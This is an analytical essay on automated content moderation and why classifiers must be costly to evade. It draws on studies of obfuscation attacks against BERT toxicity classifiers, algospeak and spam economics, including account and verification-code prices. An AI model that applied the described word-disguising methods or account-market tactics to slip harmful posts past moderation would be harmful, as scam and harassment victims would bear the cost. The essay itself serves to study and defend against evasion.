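# Why content moderation classifiers must be costly to evade

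## What does automated moderation do, and what is evasion?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, advertisements and accounts an online platform will carry, and acting on those that break its rules. Large platforms leave much of this work to software, mainly moderation classifiers, which score content or accounts for likely rule-breaking so that the platform can remove them, limit their spread or send them to a human reviewer. Some people whose posts are stopped will change them and try again. If the new version gets through and still serves its purpose, they have evaded the classifier. How much a platform gains from automation depends a good deal on how hard it is to do this.

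*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, traces automated moderation back to spam filters and lists of banned keywords. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist material as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content the company removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators at work just as social media use surged, and platforms automated more of the work. EFF asked at the time that they do so only temporarily, and with transparency and easy appeals. By July 2026 EFF had concluded that automation was permanent, and that the remaining question was under what conditions companies should use it.

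EFF worries mostly that the software wrongly takes down evidence of human rights abuses, legitimate LGBTQ posts, and speech in languages with little training data. The one clear benefit it grants is that machines can spare badly paid moderators from looking at horrific material, though the people who label training data face much the same thing. Evasion is the opposite failure, in which rule-breaking content stays up. A platform that reduces one kind of failure tends to get more of the other.

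### One post through the pipeline

A scam post might offer running shoes from a well-known sports shop at a very low price, show the shop's real logo, and link to a fake copy of its website.

The platform first compares the post with material it has already removed. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, divides automated tools into hash-matching and predictive machine learning, and this step is hash-matching. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The platform keeps a list of hashes of banned pictures and checks the hash of each upload against it. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms also use fingerprints that are similar when two pictures look alike. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the company acts on new content that matches or nearly matches known violating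 content, and its software can do this millions of times.

If nothing matches, the post goes to the predictive tools. A classifier trained on thousands of earlier human decisions scores how likely the post is to break a particular rule. Say the shoe post gets 0.87 for fraud. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the score to delete the post, demote it, or send it to a person. A score above a set threshold triggers an action, and a platform can have several thresholds. It might delete posts that score 0.95 or above for fraud, and show posts that score from 0.8 up to 0.95 to fewer people while they wait for review.

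At 0.87, our post joins a queue for human review. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as a typical case for such review, because whether a remark is bullying often depends on how two people know each other. Slurs are another, because a word that one speaker uses as abuse can be used by another for self-empowerment. Meta ranks the queue by potential harm rather than order of arrival, having found that reviewers were spending too much time on mild or plainly harmless posts. It also lets software settle some user reports without human involvement.

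The last step is appeal. If the shop was genuine, its owner can contest the removal, and the platform may restore the post. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures since the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so 30% is not the error rate for moderation as a whole.

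### Why people cannot do it all

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion such statements for the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The share is much higher on some platforms. TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads. IT-Online reported that automated tools detected and took down 178 million of them.

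Those counts leave out everything the software checked and let through. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's undated page *Detecting violations* puts the number of reviewers at over 15,000. Even at two hundred billion items, that would be more than 13 million per reviewer per quarter. People can therefore review only a tiny fraction of the items, which software selects.

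Until recently that software consisted mostly of specialised classifiers, each with one job, such as finding nudity in photographs. It now also includes large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) described Meta testing LLM-based tools while cutting back on outside moderators. The appeal is partly broader coverage. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) claims coverage of languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and a better grasp of slang, code words and emoji. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes that older classifiers also struggle with satire and changing language.

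LLMs are taking over moderation work from people as well as from older software. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that LLMs already handle half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people, with 90% planned for some content types by the end of 2026. In Meta's tests, the LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. But employees call the change "a mess" and say that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both could be right, since average performance can improve while performance in some languages gets worse. Neither article gives a figure for posts deliberately altered to evade the system.

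### Measuring a classifier

Suppose 1,000 posts reach a fraud classifier with its threshold at 0.8, and 100 of them really are fraudulent.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, 80 of 89, or about 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the classifier wrongly flags, 9 of 900, or 1%. The last two are easy to confuse because both depend on the same nine wrongly flagged posts, but precision depends on their share of the 89 flagged posts, while the false positive rate is their share of the 900 permitted posts.

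Now lower the threshold to 0.6. The classifier might catch 90 of the fraudulent posts and wrongly flag 45 of the honest ones. Recall rises to 90%, precision falls to two in three, and the false positive rate goes up to 5%. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other; to reduce both, the platform needs a better classifier. (Real feeds also hold a far smaller share of rule-breaking posts than one in ten, which lowers precision further.)

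Platforms publish some of this. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta gets such figures by having people re-examine a sample of the content it acted on (*Precision*, 2025). TikTok reported 97.6% for its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today, but the two companies' figures are not really comparable because Meta's also cover decisions by human reviewers. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. This error rate looks far better because it is a share of everything posted, most of which was never in question.

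Recall is harder to measure, because a platform has to estimate how much it missed. The figure in company reports that looks most like recall is the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. That 92% excludes scam ads that Meta never removed. Zuckerberg's 99% in 2018 was also a proactive rate, and a platform could reach it while missing most of the extremist content on its site.

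### Ordinary errors and evasion

The 20 fraudulent posts that moderation missed in the table are ordinary errors that nobody caused on purpose. In an example from Meta, a user takes a screenshot of a misleading picture and captures the computer's menu bar with it, so matching software that is too strict treats the screenshot as a new image. The user probably just wanted to share the picture.

Evasion is different in that someone chooses the input because the classifier will misjudge it. The file may be the same screenshot, but recall may no longer predict the poster's chances of being stopped. Recall is measured on a sample, so it predicts those chances only while new posts arise in the same way as the sample did. At 80% recall, a person who posts fraud without thinking about the classifier has an 80% chance of being stopped each time, but that figure doesn't apply to a person who has found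 a version that passes and can post it repeatedly.

Tests of evasion therefore need their own measures. If the people who wrote the 80 posts that the classifier caught alter them, and 60 then pass, the attack success rate is 75%. This rate is the share of items first caught that pass after alteration. Recall under attack, which is recall measured on the altered items, is 25%, even though the classifier and its threshold are the same as in the table.

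An altered post that passes moderation should count as a success for its author only if it keeps its payload, the part that must survive any change for the attack to be worth making. In the shoe scam, the payload is a working link to the fake shop. If the scammer gets the post through only by deleting that link, the attack has failed, because the remaining picture of shoes is harmless. In harassment, the payload may be an insult that the victim will still recognise as one.

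Adaptive attackers, who watch what a platform blocks and change their method in response, give platforms the most trouble. Meta (2026) says this happens constantly in illicit drug sales and scams, and lists both among the work it wants to move from people to its newer AI systems. The company therefore intends to rely most on automation in some of the areas where people try hardest to evade it.

### Checks on accounts

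Platforms also score the account behind each post, separately from its content. A content classifier works from the words, the image or the link, while account checks use signs of who is posting and how they behave. In one case that Meta describes, somebody logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looks innocent on its own, but together they suggested a hijacking, and the system blocked it. Meta similarly combines profile details with posting patterns to catch people who impersonate celebrities, and doesn't rely on matching names.

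Someone evades a content classifier by getting a prohibited post accepted as a permitted one, and evades an account check by getting an account accepted as that of a genuine, well-behaved person. Evading one does not mean evading the other, which is a large part of why platforms run both. A scam advertisement can match an honest shop's word for word, in which case only the account behind it offers any clue. Conversely, when someone posts a threat from a real account they have used for ten years, the account's history is clean and all the evidence is in the text. The penalties differ too, since removing a post takes away only that post, while removing an account also takes away its followers, history and future posts.

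Platforms also act against large numbers of accounts. Meta (2026) reported under the EU's disinformation code that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. TikTok removed 86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*. A single operator can run many accounts, so these totals are not counts of people.

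### Who breaks the rules

How well any of these checks works depends on who is posting. A careless user, like the person with the screenshot, breaks a rule unknowingly or without much thought. If the platform removes the post, this user may complain or appeal, but doesn't rework it to get past the check. Ordinary recall is a fair guide to how often a platform will stop such users.

The determined individual wants to get a particular message to a particular audience, perhaps abuse to a former partner, and will spend an evening trying. Money hardly matters to this person, and one success may be enough. They may also start out careless and become determined because a removal annoyed them.

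An operator who posts in bulk for gain can accept losing most of the posts as long as the rest bring in more than the whole effort cost, and can reuse a successful method in thousands of posts. Organised fraud is the clearest example. Besides the scam ads, Meta took down 10.9 million accounts in 2025 that it tied to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and it describes these operations as increasingly industrial. State influence campaigns use similar methods, with fake personas that post and other accounts that amplify them, but they seek political effect rather than money.

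## Does cheap evasion take away a classifier's value?

In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) argue that a classifier for toxic comments, which include hate speech, insults and profanity, is of little use if very simple changes to a comment can fool it, because determined users can then go on posting toxic content on a large scale. A useful classifier therefore has to make evasion difficult enough that people stop trying.

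This argument depends on four conditions. There must be too much content for people to review themselves, since otherwise they would catch whatever the classifier missed. Some rule-breakers must respond to a block by changing what they post. A change that works must be easy to copy, ideally with software. Readers must also still understand the altered version, or there would be no point in posting it. Kurita and colleagues mostly assumed the first two conditions. Their experiment bears on the other two, and on how much recall a classifier can lose.

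### The 2019 experiment

The researchers used two test sets labelled by crowd workers. One held about 64,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and the other held 860 tweets. They assumed an attacker who can't see the classifier's workings or scores but has a public collection of 1.8 million labelled comments. A simple program can learn from that collection which words tend to go with toxicity. A second program then disguised those words in the test comments and added harmless text, without tailoring the changes to any particular classifier.

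To check that the altered comments were still toxic, Kurita and colleagues collected 800 ratings from ten people on 200 comments, never showing one person both versions of the same comment. The raters found the original more toxic than the altered version only 14% of the time, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. This evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming, because half of the 200 comments were harmless to begin with, so the 14% may understate the effect on the toxic half.

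The best classifier they tested on ordinary text was BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. It is now long out of date, and its scores are mainly of historical interest.

| Recall | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original text | 0.914 | 0.721 |
| BERT, altered text | about 0.60 | 0.342 |
| BERT trained on altered text, altered text | 0.765 | 0.446 |
| BERT combined with a second model, both trained on altered text, altered text | 0.799 | 0.604 |

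Roughly a third of the toxic Wikipedia comments that BERT first caught got past it after a single automatic alteration, as did more than half of the tweets. Simpler classifiers mostly did worse. Logistic regression, which adds up weights for individual words, fell from 0.822 to 0.344 on the Wikipedia comments.

Training BERT on altered text recovered about half of the lost recall on Wikipedia comments and a little over a quarter on tweets. These conditions favoured the defence because the training text had been altered in the same kinds of ways as the test text. The researchers point out that a real attacker can easily switch to a different list of words. They also built a second model that learned to restore disguised words from their letters and context. The two models tended to fail on different alterations, so averaging their scores gave the best results in the table.

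The extra training made BERT worse at classifying unaltered text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.685 to 0.653 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.730 to 0.685 on tweets.

Kurita and colleagues mention that the people who wrote the comments in these datasets hadn't faced a toxicity filter, so they had no reason to disguise anything. BERT's recall of 0.914 was therefore measured on comments by people who weren't trying to evade it.

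### Could people catch what the classifier misses?

Meta's reviewers can look at only a tiny fraction of what its users post. Live chat is even harder to moderate, because a person or program has to check each message before it appears. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) describes a filter that handles billions of messages a day on Roblox, a gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children.

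If a platform instead had people look only at what other users report, they would often act too late, as research on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, suggests. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, software hid a comment only after a member had reported it, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%, probably because much of the viewing happened before anyone complained. In the second, a classifier scored posts almost as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The slowness of reporting is a real problem, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The second trial used the same classifier to hide posts and to define which ones were offensive, so a very large drop was close to guaranteed, and a disguised post that fooled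 the classifier would not have counted.

Platforms can now also send doubtful posts to a large language model for a second look, as Meta does with many review requests. This helps with the volume but doesn't restore human review as a backstop, because the model is itself a classifier that someone can try to evade.

### Do readers still understand the altered version?

The ten raters in 2019 mostly did, but the alterations they saw were fairly light. If a message is disguised heavily enough, readers will fail to understand it too. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to find that point in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. ("Algospeak" is wording meant to get past moderation software while remaining clear to other people.) They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each in seven ways at five levels of intensity, which gave 700 altered statements. Seven language models then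 judged whether each statement was misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words.

Detection and understanding both generally fell as the disguise got heavier, and whether evasion worked depended on which fell first. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, missed half of the misinformation only when statements contained an average of 2.7 code words, but a single code word was enough to stop it from reconstructing most statements. An evader who relied on unfamiliar code words would thus become unintelligible to the audience before getting past the filter. Some milder disguises stayed readable at every level, but the model still caught most of the statements. With at least one kind of alteration, detection dropped below half slightly before understanding did, which leaves a narrow range where most statements go undetected and most can still be understood.

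The experiment's main weakness is that it used language models as readers. A model given an invented code word in a single sentence has no context for interpreting it, whereas a group that has used the word for months understands it at once. Fillies and colleagues' theory allows for this, since shared background lets a group tolerate more disguise, but they didn't test it on people. So the limit they found is probably strict for someone who wants to mislead strangers and less strict for a closed community. It may also be less strict for harassment, where only the victim needs to understand the message.

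### Can others copy a method that works?

Kurita and colleagues showed that software can alter comments at almost no cost per comment. People also copy evasion tricks from each other without software. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities that promote eating disorders and respond to each new ban on terms with new shared substitutes and visual references, which members recognise and outsiders don't. On Roblox, Kaushik and Hasan saw players using tricks known from other platforms and others suited to the game's chat window.

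But when many people copy a method, the platform is also more likely to notice it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to move first. Once a fixed method is in wide use, the platform can collect examples and train on them. It can easily find a trick that appears in a hundred thousand posts, even if it might never have noticed the same trick when one person used it twice. Retraining may not fully restore the classifier, though. In the 2019 experiment, BERT recovered only part of its recall even after training on the same kinds of alteration it would face. The argument therefore holds if copying outpaces retraining for a while, which may mean only a few days for an attacker who can post thousands of times a day.

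### How many rule-breakers adapt?

This is where the argument is most open to attack. If hardly anyone adapts, a fragile classifier still stops nearly everybody.

The most direct count comes from OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites and sells moderation tools. In 2020 it began warning some commenters that their comment seemed to break the rules, and gave them one chance to change it. According to Simon, in *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*, 36% posted the comment unchanged, 34% edited it, 18% tested the system by posting again, and 12% gave up. OpenWeb also sorted hundreds of the edited comments by hand. Some people had removed or replaced the offensive words, some had complained about the warning or changed the wrong part, and some had disguised the offensive word to trick the filter. So fewer than 34% of the people warned tried to trick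 the filter by editing. (Some of those who posted again may have been probing it too.)

The pattern held as OpenWeb expanded the feature. Lang reports in *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* that in January 2021, when 1.9 million comments drew a warning, 33% of users edited and 16% reposted. The share who left rose to 21%. These figures shouldn't be applied to fraud, because they come from a vendor describing its own product and because irritated newspaper readers are not much like organised scammers.

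A Reddit experiment may show both kinds of reaction. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) studied a feature that warns people, as they draft a post, if it breaks a community's rules. Among 97,616 users, those with the feature had 34.9% fewer posts removed by Reddit's automatic filter. Most of that drop probably came from people honestly correcting their posts or deciding not to post. Among users who did post, however, human moderators removed 17.7% more from those who had the feature. The researchers suspect that some users learned from the warnings how to get past the automatic filter, but they caution that this comparison is shaky because the warnings also changed who went on to post.

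Some people keep trying to get past a filter after it blocks them. Kaushik and Hasan collected about two million Roblox messages and read the chat histories of 94 players whose messages the filter had blocked, in whole or in part, at least seven times. These players reworked their messages after each block and got better at it. Because the researchers picked players with many blocked messages, we can't tell from their sample how common such persistence is. Across the whole collection, however, they found that a small group of players accounted for most of the blocked messages.

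Larger studies suggest that the typical person doesn't persist. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, involving 9.3 million users, or fewer than 1.3 events per user. Most of these users never had another post moderated. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used a dataset of 412 million Facebook comments to compare those that scored just above the threshold for automatic deletion with those just below it. Users whose comments scored just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. For first-time offenders, deletion and the accompanying warning reduced that number by about 0.12. Repeat offenders also improved. Hiding a comment without telling its author made no significant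 difference.

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers count only the later rule-breaking that moderators or their software caught. A user who has learned to evade the classifier therefore leaves the same record as one who has learned to follow the rules. Zhou and colleagues warn that continued posting after a removal could reflect either evasion or compliance, and their measure counts people as compliant if they keep posting and rarely get caught again.

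The Nextdoor trials offer a partial check, because Grüning and Katsaros also counted the posts that other members reported, and that number didn't change significantly either. But Nextdoor didn't tell members when it hid their posts, so they had little reason to change anything. Members also sign up with real names and home addresses. A platform that tells users what it has blocked, as fairness usually requires, gives determined users more information to help them evade its classifier.

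So most people who get caught probably don't try to evade the classifier, although nobody has a good figure for how many do. That is a serious objection to Kurita and colleagues, and Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same point about malware a year earlier. Software that detects malicious programs by their statistical features is imperfect, and those who deploy it often assume that a motivated attacker can fool it. They use it where attackers have little economic reason to bother, for example against known malware used by unsophisticated people. Gilmer and colleagues add that a faulty classifier may still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to change. They are defending imperfect classifiers, but this is close to Kurita and colleagues' conclusion.

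### What a minority of adapters can do

Suppose people make 1,000,000 violating posts and the classifier's recall on ordinary posts is 0.91, about the same as BERT's recall on Wikipedia comments. If nobody evades the classifier, 90,000 posts get through.

Now suppose that 20% of the violating posts come from adapters, and that recall on their posts is 0.10. The classifier misses 72,000 of the 800,000 ordinary posts, the same rate as before, and 180,000 of the adapters' 200,000. In total, 252,000 posts get through, nearly three times as many as before, and overall recall falls to about 75%. This is a large loss, but the classifier still stops enough violating posts that any sensible platform would keep using it.

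But with a working method and some software, the adapters might post ten times as much, or 2,000,000 posts, of which 1,800,000 would get through. Adding the 72,000 ordinary posts that get through brings the total missed to about 1.87 million, and overall recall falls to about 33%. The classifier still catches ordinary posts at the same rate, but they are now a minority of the posts it should catch.

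In general, let *a* be the adapters' original share of violating posts and *k* the factor by which they increase their posting. With *r* for recall on ordinary posts and *e* for recall on evasive ones, the number that get through out of an original *N* is

*N* × [(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) + *ak*(1 − *e*)].

As *k* grows, overall recall falls towards *e*, however high *r* is. The table shows the number of posts that get through, with overall recall in brackets, for *r* = 0.91 and *e* = 0.10.

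| Adapters' original share | Same volume | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98,100 (90%) | 179,100 (84%) | 989,100 (50%) |
| 5% | 130,500 (87%) | 535,500 (63%) | 4,585,500 (23%) |
| 20% | 252,000 (75%) | 1,872,000 (33%) | 18,072,000 (13%) |

The recall of 0.10 on evasive posts is an assumption, and a pessimistic one compared with the 2019 results. BERT had a recall of 0.60 on altered Wikipedia comments. At that recall, the case with 20% evasion and ten times the volume would let through 872,000 posts instead of 1.87 million. But Kurita's attacker never saw what got blocked, and an attacker who can see that and try again should do better.

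The quantity *a* is a share of posts, but most of the evidence that people don't adapt comes from counting people. On Roblox, a small group sent most of the blocked messages. If groups like that are also the ones who adapt, one rule-breaker in a hundred could easily account for a fifth of the posts. The posts also differ in harm, and the careless insults that a fragile classifier still catches may matter much less than the fraud or grooming messages it misses.

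Kurita and colleagues' argument therefore needs a qualification. A classifier that is easy to evade still has value, because it works on everyone who doesn't try to evade it. How much value it loses depends on the adapters' share of the posts and on how far they can scale up their posting. Someone determined to reach one former partner may have a *k* of two or three, and has little effect on overall recall, however much harm the messages do. For an operator with software and a supply of accounts, *k* is limited mostly by what each additional post costs.

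## When does an attack still pay once a filter is in place?

A simple formula shows when posting in bulk for money still pays. Suppose a spammer spends *F* dollars finding a way to disguise posts, then sends *N* of them before the platform blocks the method. Each post costs *c* to make and send. The platform catches a share *d* of them, and each catch costs the spammer an account priced at *a*. A post that passes brings in *v* on average. The attack pays when

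*N* × [(1 − *d*)*v* − *c* − *da*] > *F*.

The bracket is the average profit per post, which is the income from posts that pass minus the costs of sending posts and replacing lost accounts. The letter *a* now stands for the price of an account, not the adapters' share of posts. The quantity *d* is recall under attack, measured on this spammer's posts.

### An example with invented numbers

Let *v* be $0.001, *c* $0.0001, *a* $0.10 and *F* $2,000. None of these figures comes from a real campaign.

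If the platform catches 90% of the posts, the average post brings in a hundredth of a cent. That just covers the cost of sending it, but the spammer also loses nine cents' worth of accounts per post, so sending more posts increases the loss.

Suppose the spammer pays the $2,000 and finds a disguise that cuts *d* to 0.005. The platform then catches one post in 200, so an account lasts for 200 posts on average and adds $0.0005 to the cost of each. The profit per post is $0.000995 − $0.0001 − $0.0005, or $0.000395. The spammer recovers the $2,000 after about 5.1 million posts, which use up about 25,000 accounts.

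If the platform blocks the method after 1 million posts, the spammer has earned $395, for a net loss of about $1,605. Doubling the account price to 20 cents works even better for the platform, because the spammer then loses about a hundredth of a cent on each post and can't profit at any volume. In both cases the classifier still misses 99.5% of the disguised posts.

Setting the bracket to zero gives the catch rate at which the profit disappears:

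*d* = (*v* − *c*) / (*v* + *a*).

With the numbers above, the platform has to catch about 0.9% of spam posts. If the spammer loses only the post when caught, and not the account, *a* is zero and the platform has to catch 90%. If the platform closes an account only after ten violations, each catch costs the spammer one cent on average, and the platform has to catch about 8%.

The low figure also depends on each post being worth very little. If a post that gets through is worth a dollar, the platform has to catch 91% of posts to make the attack unprofitable, even when each caught post costs the attacker a ten-cent account. Account prices therefore protect a platform much better against bulk spam than against fraud that takes large sums from a few victims.

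### What the defender can change

Raising *d* reduces the spammer's profit because fewer posts earn anything and accounts run out faster. In the example, each extra percentage point costs the spammer about a tenth of a cent per post, as much as a passing post is worth. But the formula assumes that a caught post earns nothing. If the platform removes the post a day late, the spammer may already have collected most of *v* and loses only the account.

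A platform can lower *v* without catching more posts, for example by showing doubtful ones to fewer people or by disabling their links. Others can lower it by disrupting payments. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) surveys a decade of research on criminal markets and finds that this had some of the strongest effects. In one study it cites, three banks handled payments for 95% of the web addresses that spam advertised. When owners of pharmaceutical and software brands reported such sales to the card networks in 2011 and 2012, they disrupted payments for months at a time.

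The cost of sending, *c*, goes up when a platform limits how fast an account can post or requires a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. At the time of the survey, workers in poor countries solved CAPTCHAs for $1 to $2 per thousand, or 0.1 to 0.2 cents each. At that price, one CAPTCHA per post would wipe out the profit in the example. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about automated schemes with low returns.

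*F* and *N* matter only if the bracket is positive. A platform raises *F* by hiding its scores and limiting how many attempts a person can make, and it lowers *N* by noticing new methods quickly. Spammers can split *F* by copying or selling a method, which may bring each spammer's share close to zero, but wide copying also tends to lower *N*.

A spammer may also leave a platform well before the profit there reaches zero if another platform pays better, so a successful filter can push some of the spam elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and Thomas and colleagues expect it after any successful intervention.

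### How thin are the margins?

Outsiders can't easily measure the value of a message that gets past a filter, but *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) did so for email. The researchers studied Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers) that sent spam on its operators' orders. They ran eight infected machines of their own that relayed these orders, and changed the links in them so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. They counted anyone who tried to check out as a buyer and showed that person an error page.

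| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, 26 days in 2008 | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. The going rate for sending spam was a little under $80 per million, according to press reports, so a customer of the botnet would have paid over $25,000 for the campaign. Assuming that the spammer also had to share the income with the pharmacy, Kanich and colleagues estimated that paying for delivery would be profitable only at a twentieth of the going rate.

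Yet the spam continued, and the researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending it for themselves, so their main expense would have been the labour of perhaps two or three good programmers. The eight machines handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign would have earned about $7,000 a day. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only 28 purchases, and the researchers warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. But they thought the profit was probably small enough for new defences to threaten it.

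Good filters alone had not stopped it. Kanich and colleagues arranged for Storm to send the same spam to test accounts of theirs. Fewer than seven in 100,000 of these emails reached the inbox at Gmail, fewer than two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. So *d* was above 99.99% at three of the largest providers. Many smaller mail domains, however, appeared to have no effective filter at all, and a spammer who writes to everyone needs to make money only on the average. (The same applies to a classifier that works well in English and badly in thirty other languages.)

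Storm's operators could also replace the machines they lost. A widely used blacklist identified many of Storm's machines quickly, with a median delay of an hour and a half for those listed after they began sending spam. But the operators ran other campaigns to infect more computers, which the researchers estimated could add 3,500 to 8,500 a day. Infected computers served the same purpose as accounts on a platform, and they cost the operators almost nothing.

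### What does an account cost?

Operators who want thousands of social media accounts usually buy them. The 2015 survey describes technical barriers to bulk registration as "in truth financial barriers", because someone will get past each one for a fee. The only expensive barrier was requiring a working phone number, which by the survey's figures raised the price of a thousand Google accounts from about $30 to as much as $500.

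Iatskiv, Grier, McCoy and their colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined 300,000 more from Google's records (*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, 2014). According to the study's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, merchants charged $85 to $500 per thousand accounts, and Google disabled 68% of the first batch within a month. A buyer who left accounts unused for that month would have paid about three times the list price for each one that still worked.

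The market price of accounts fell by 30–40% during the study, while merchants were using free internet phone numbers to pass the phone check. In January 2014 Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each, as it did with numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. The price then returned to its earlier level. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts. Only 12% used numbers from the internet phone company that had supplied 80% before, but merchants had found other suppliers, including some the researchers had not seen before.

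*New research*, a post on Google's security blog (Thomas and Bursztein, 2015), describes the result as making accounts 30–40% more expensive. That description is fair but incomplete, because Google was reversing an earlier price fall of 30–40%. Undoing such a fall takes a rise of 43–67%, so one of the two figures is probably imprecise. In the invented example, a 40% rise would lift the account price from 10 cents to 14. This would halve the profit per post and double the break-even volume to about 10 million posts. The attack would still pay if the method lasted that long, but it would stop paying at an account price of about 18 cents.

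Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them, but it did nothing to make new accounts harder to register. The price rose only until merchants replaced their stock, and according to the 2015 survey, they were selling again within two weeks.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) analyses a year of prices from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks sellers of the text-message codes needed to open accounts on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 for a Japanese number and $3.24 for an Australian one, but only $0.26 for an American, $0.10 for a British and $0.08 for a Russian one (University of Cambridge, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, 2025). The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive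 SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

Prices also differ between platforms. The global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The next table shows how these prices would affect the spammer in the example, with the invented *v* and *c* unchanged.

| Price of a lost account | Catch rate at which profit disappears | Posts per lost account at that rate |
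|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (Meta, global average) | 1.1% | 90 |
| $0.26 (American number) | 0.34% | 290 |
| $1.02 (WhatsApp, global average) | 0.09% | 1,130 |
| $4.93 (Japanese number) | 0.02% | 5,480 |

A verification code is only part of the cost of an account, and it doesn't always work. The Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller but over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Platforms reject many of the cheap virtual numbers but find it much harder to tell a seller's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. If both sellers charged ten cents per attempt, an attacker would spend about 48 cents on codes for each working account with the worse seller and about 11 cents with the better one. Failed attempts can also lead a platform to ban the internet address they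 came from.

High prices in Japan don't necessarily protect Japanese users. On Facebook or Instagram, an operator can register an account in a country where numbers are cheap and use it to address people anywhere. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, which reveals its country, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy local numbers. The researchers found that prices rose in the 30 days before 61 national elections by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but they found no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. Extra demand from influence campaigns is a likely explanation, though the prices don't identify the buyers.

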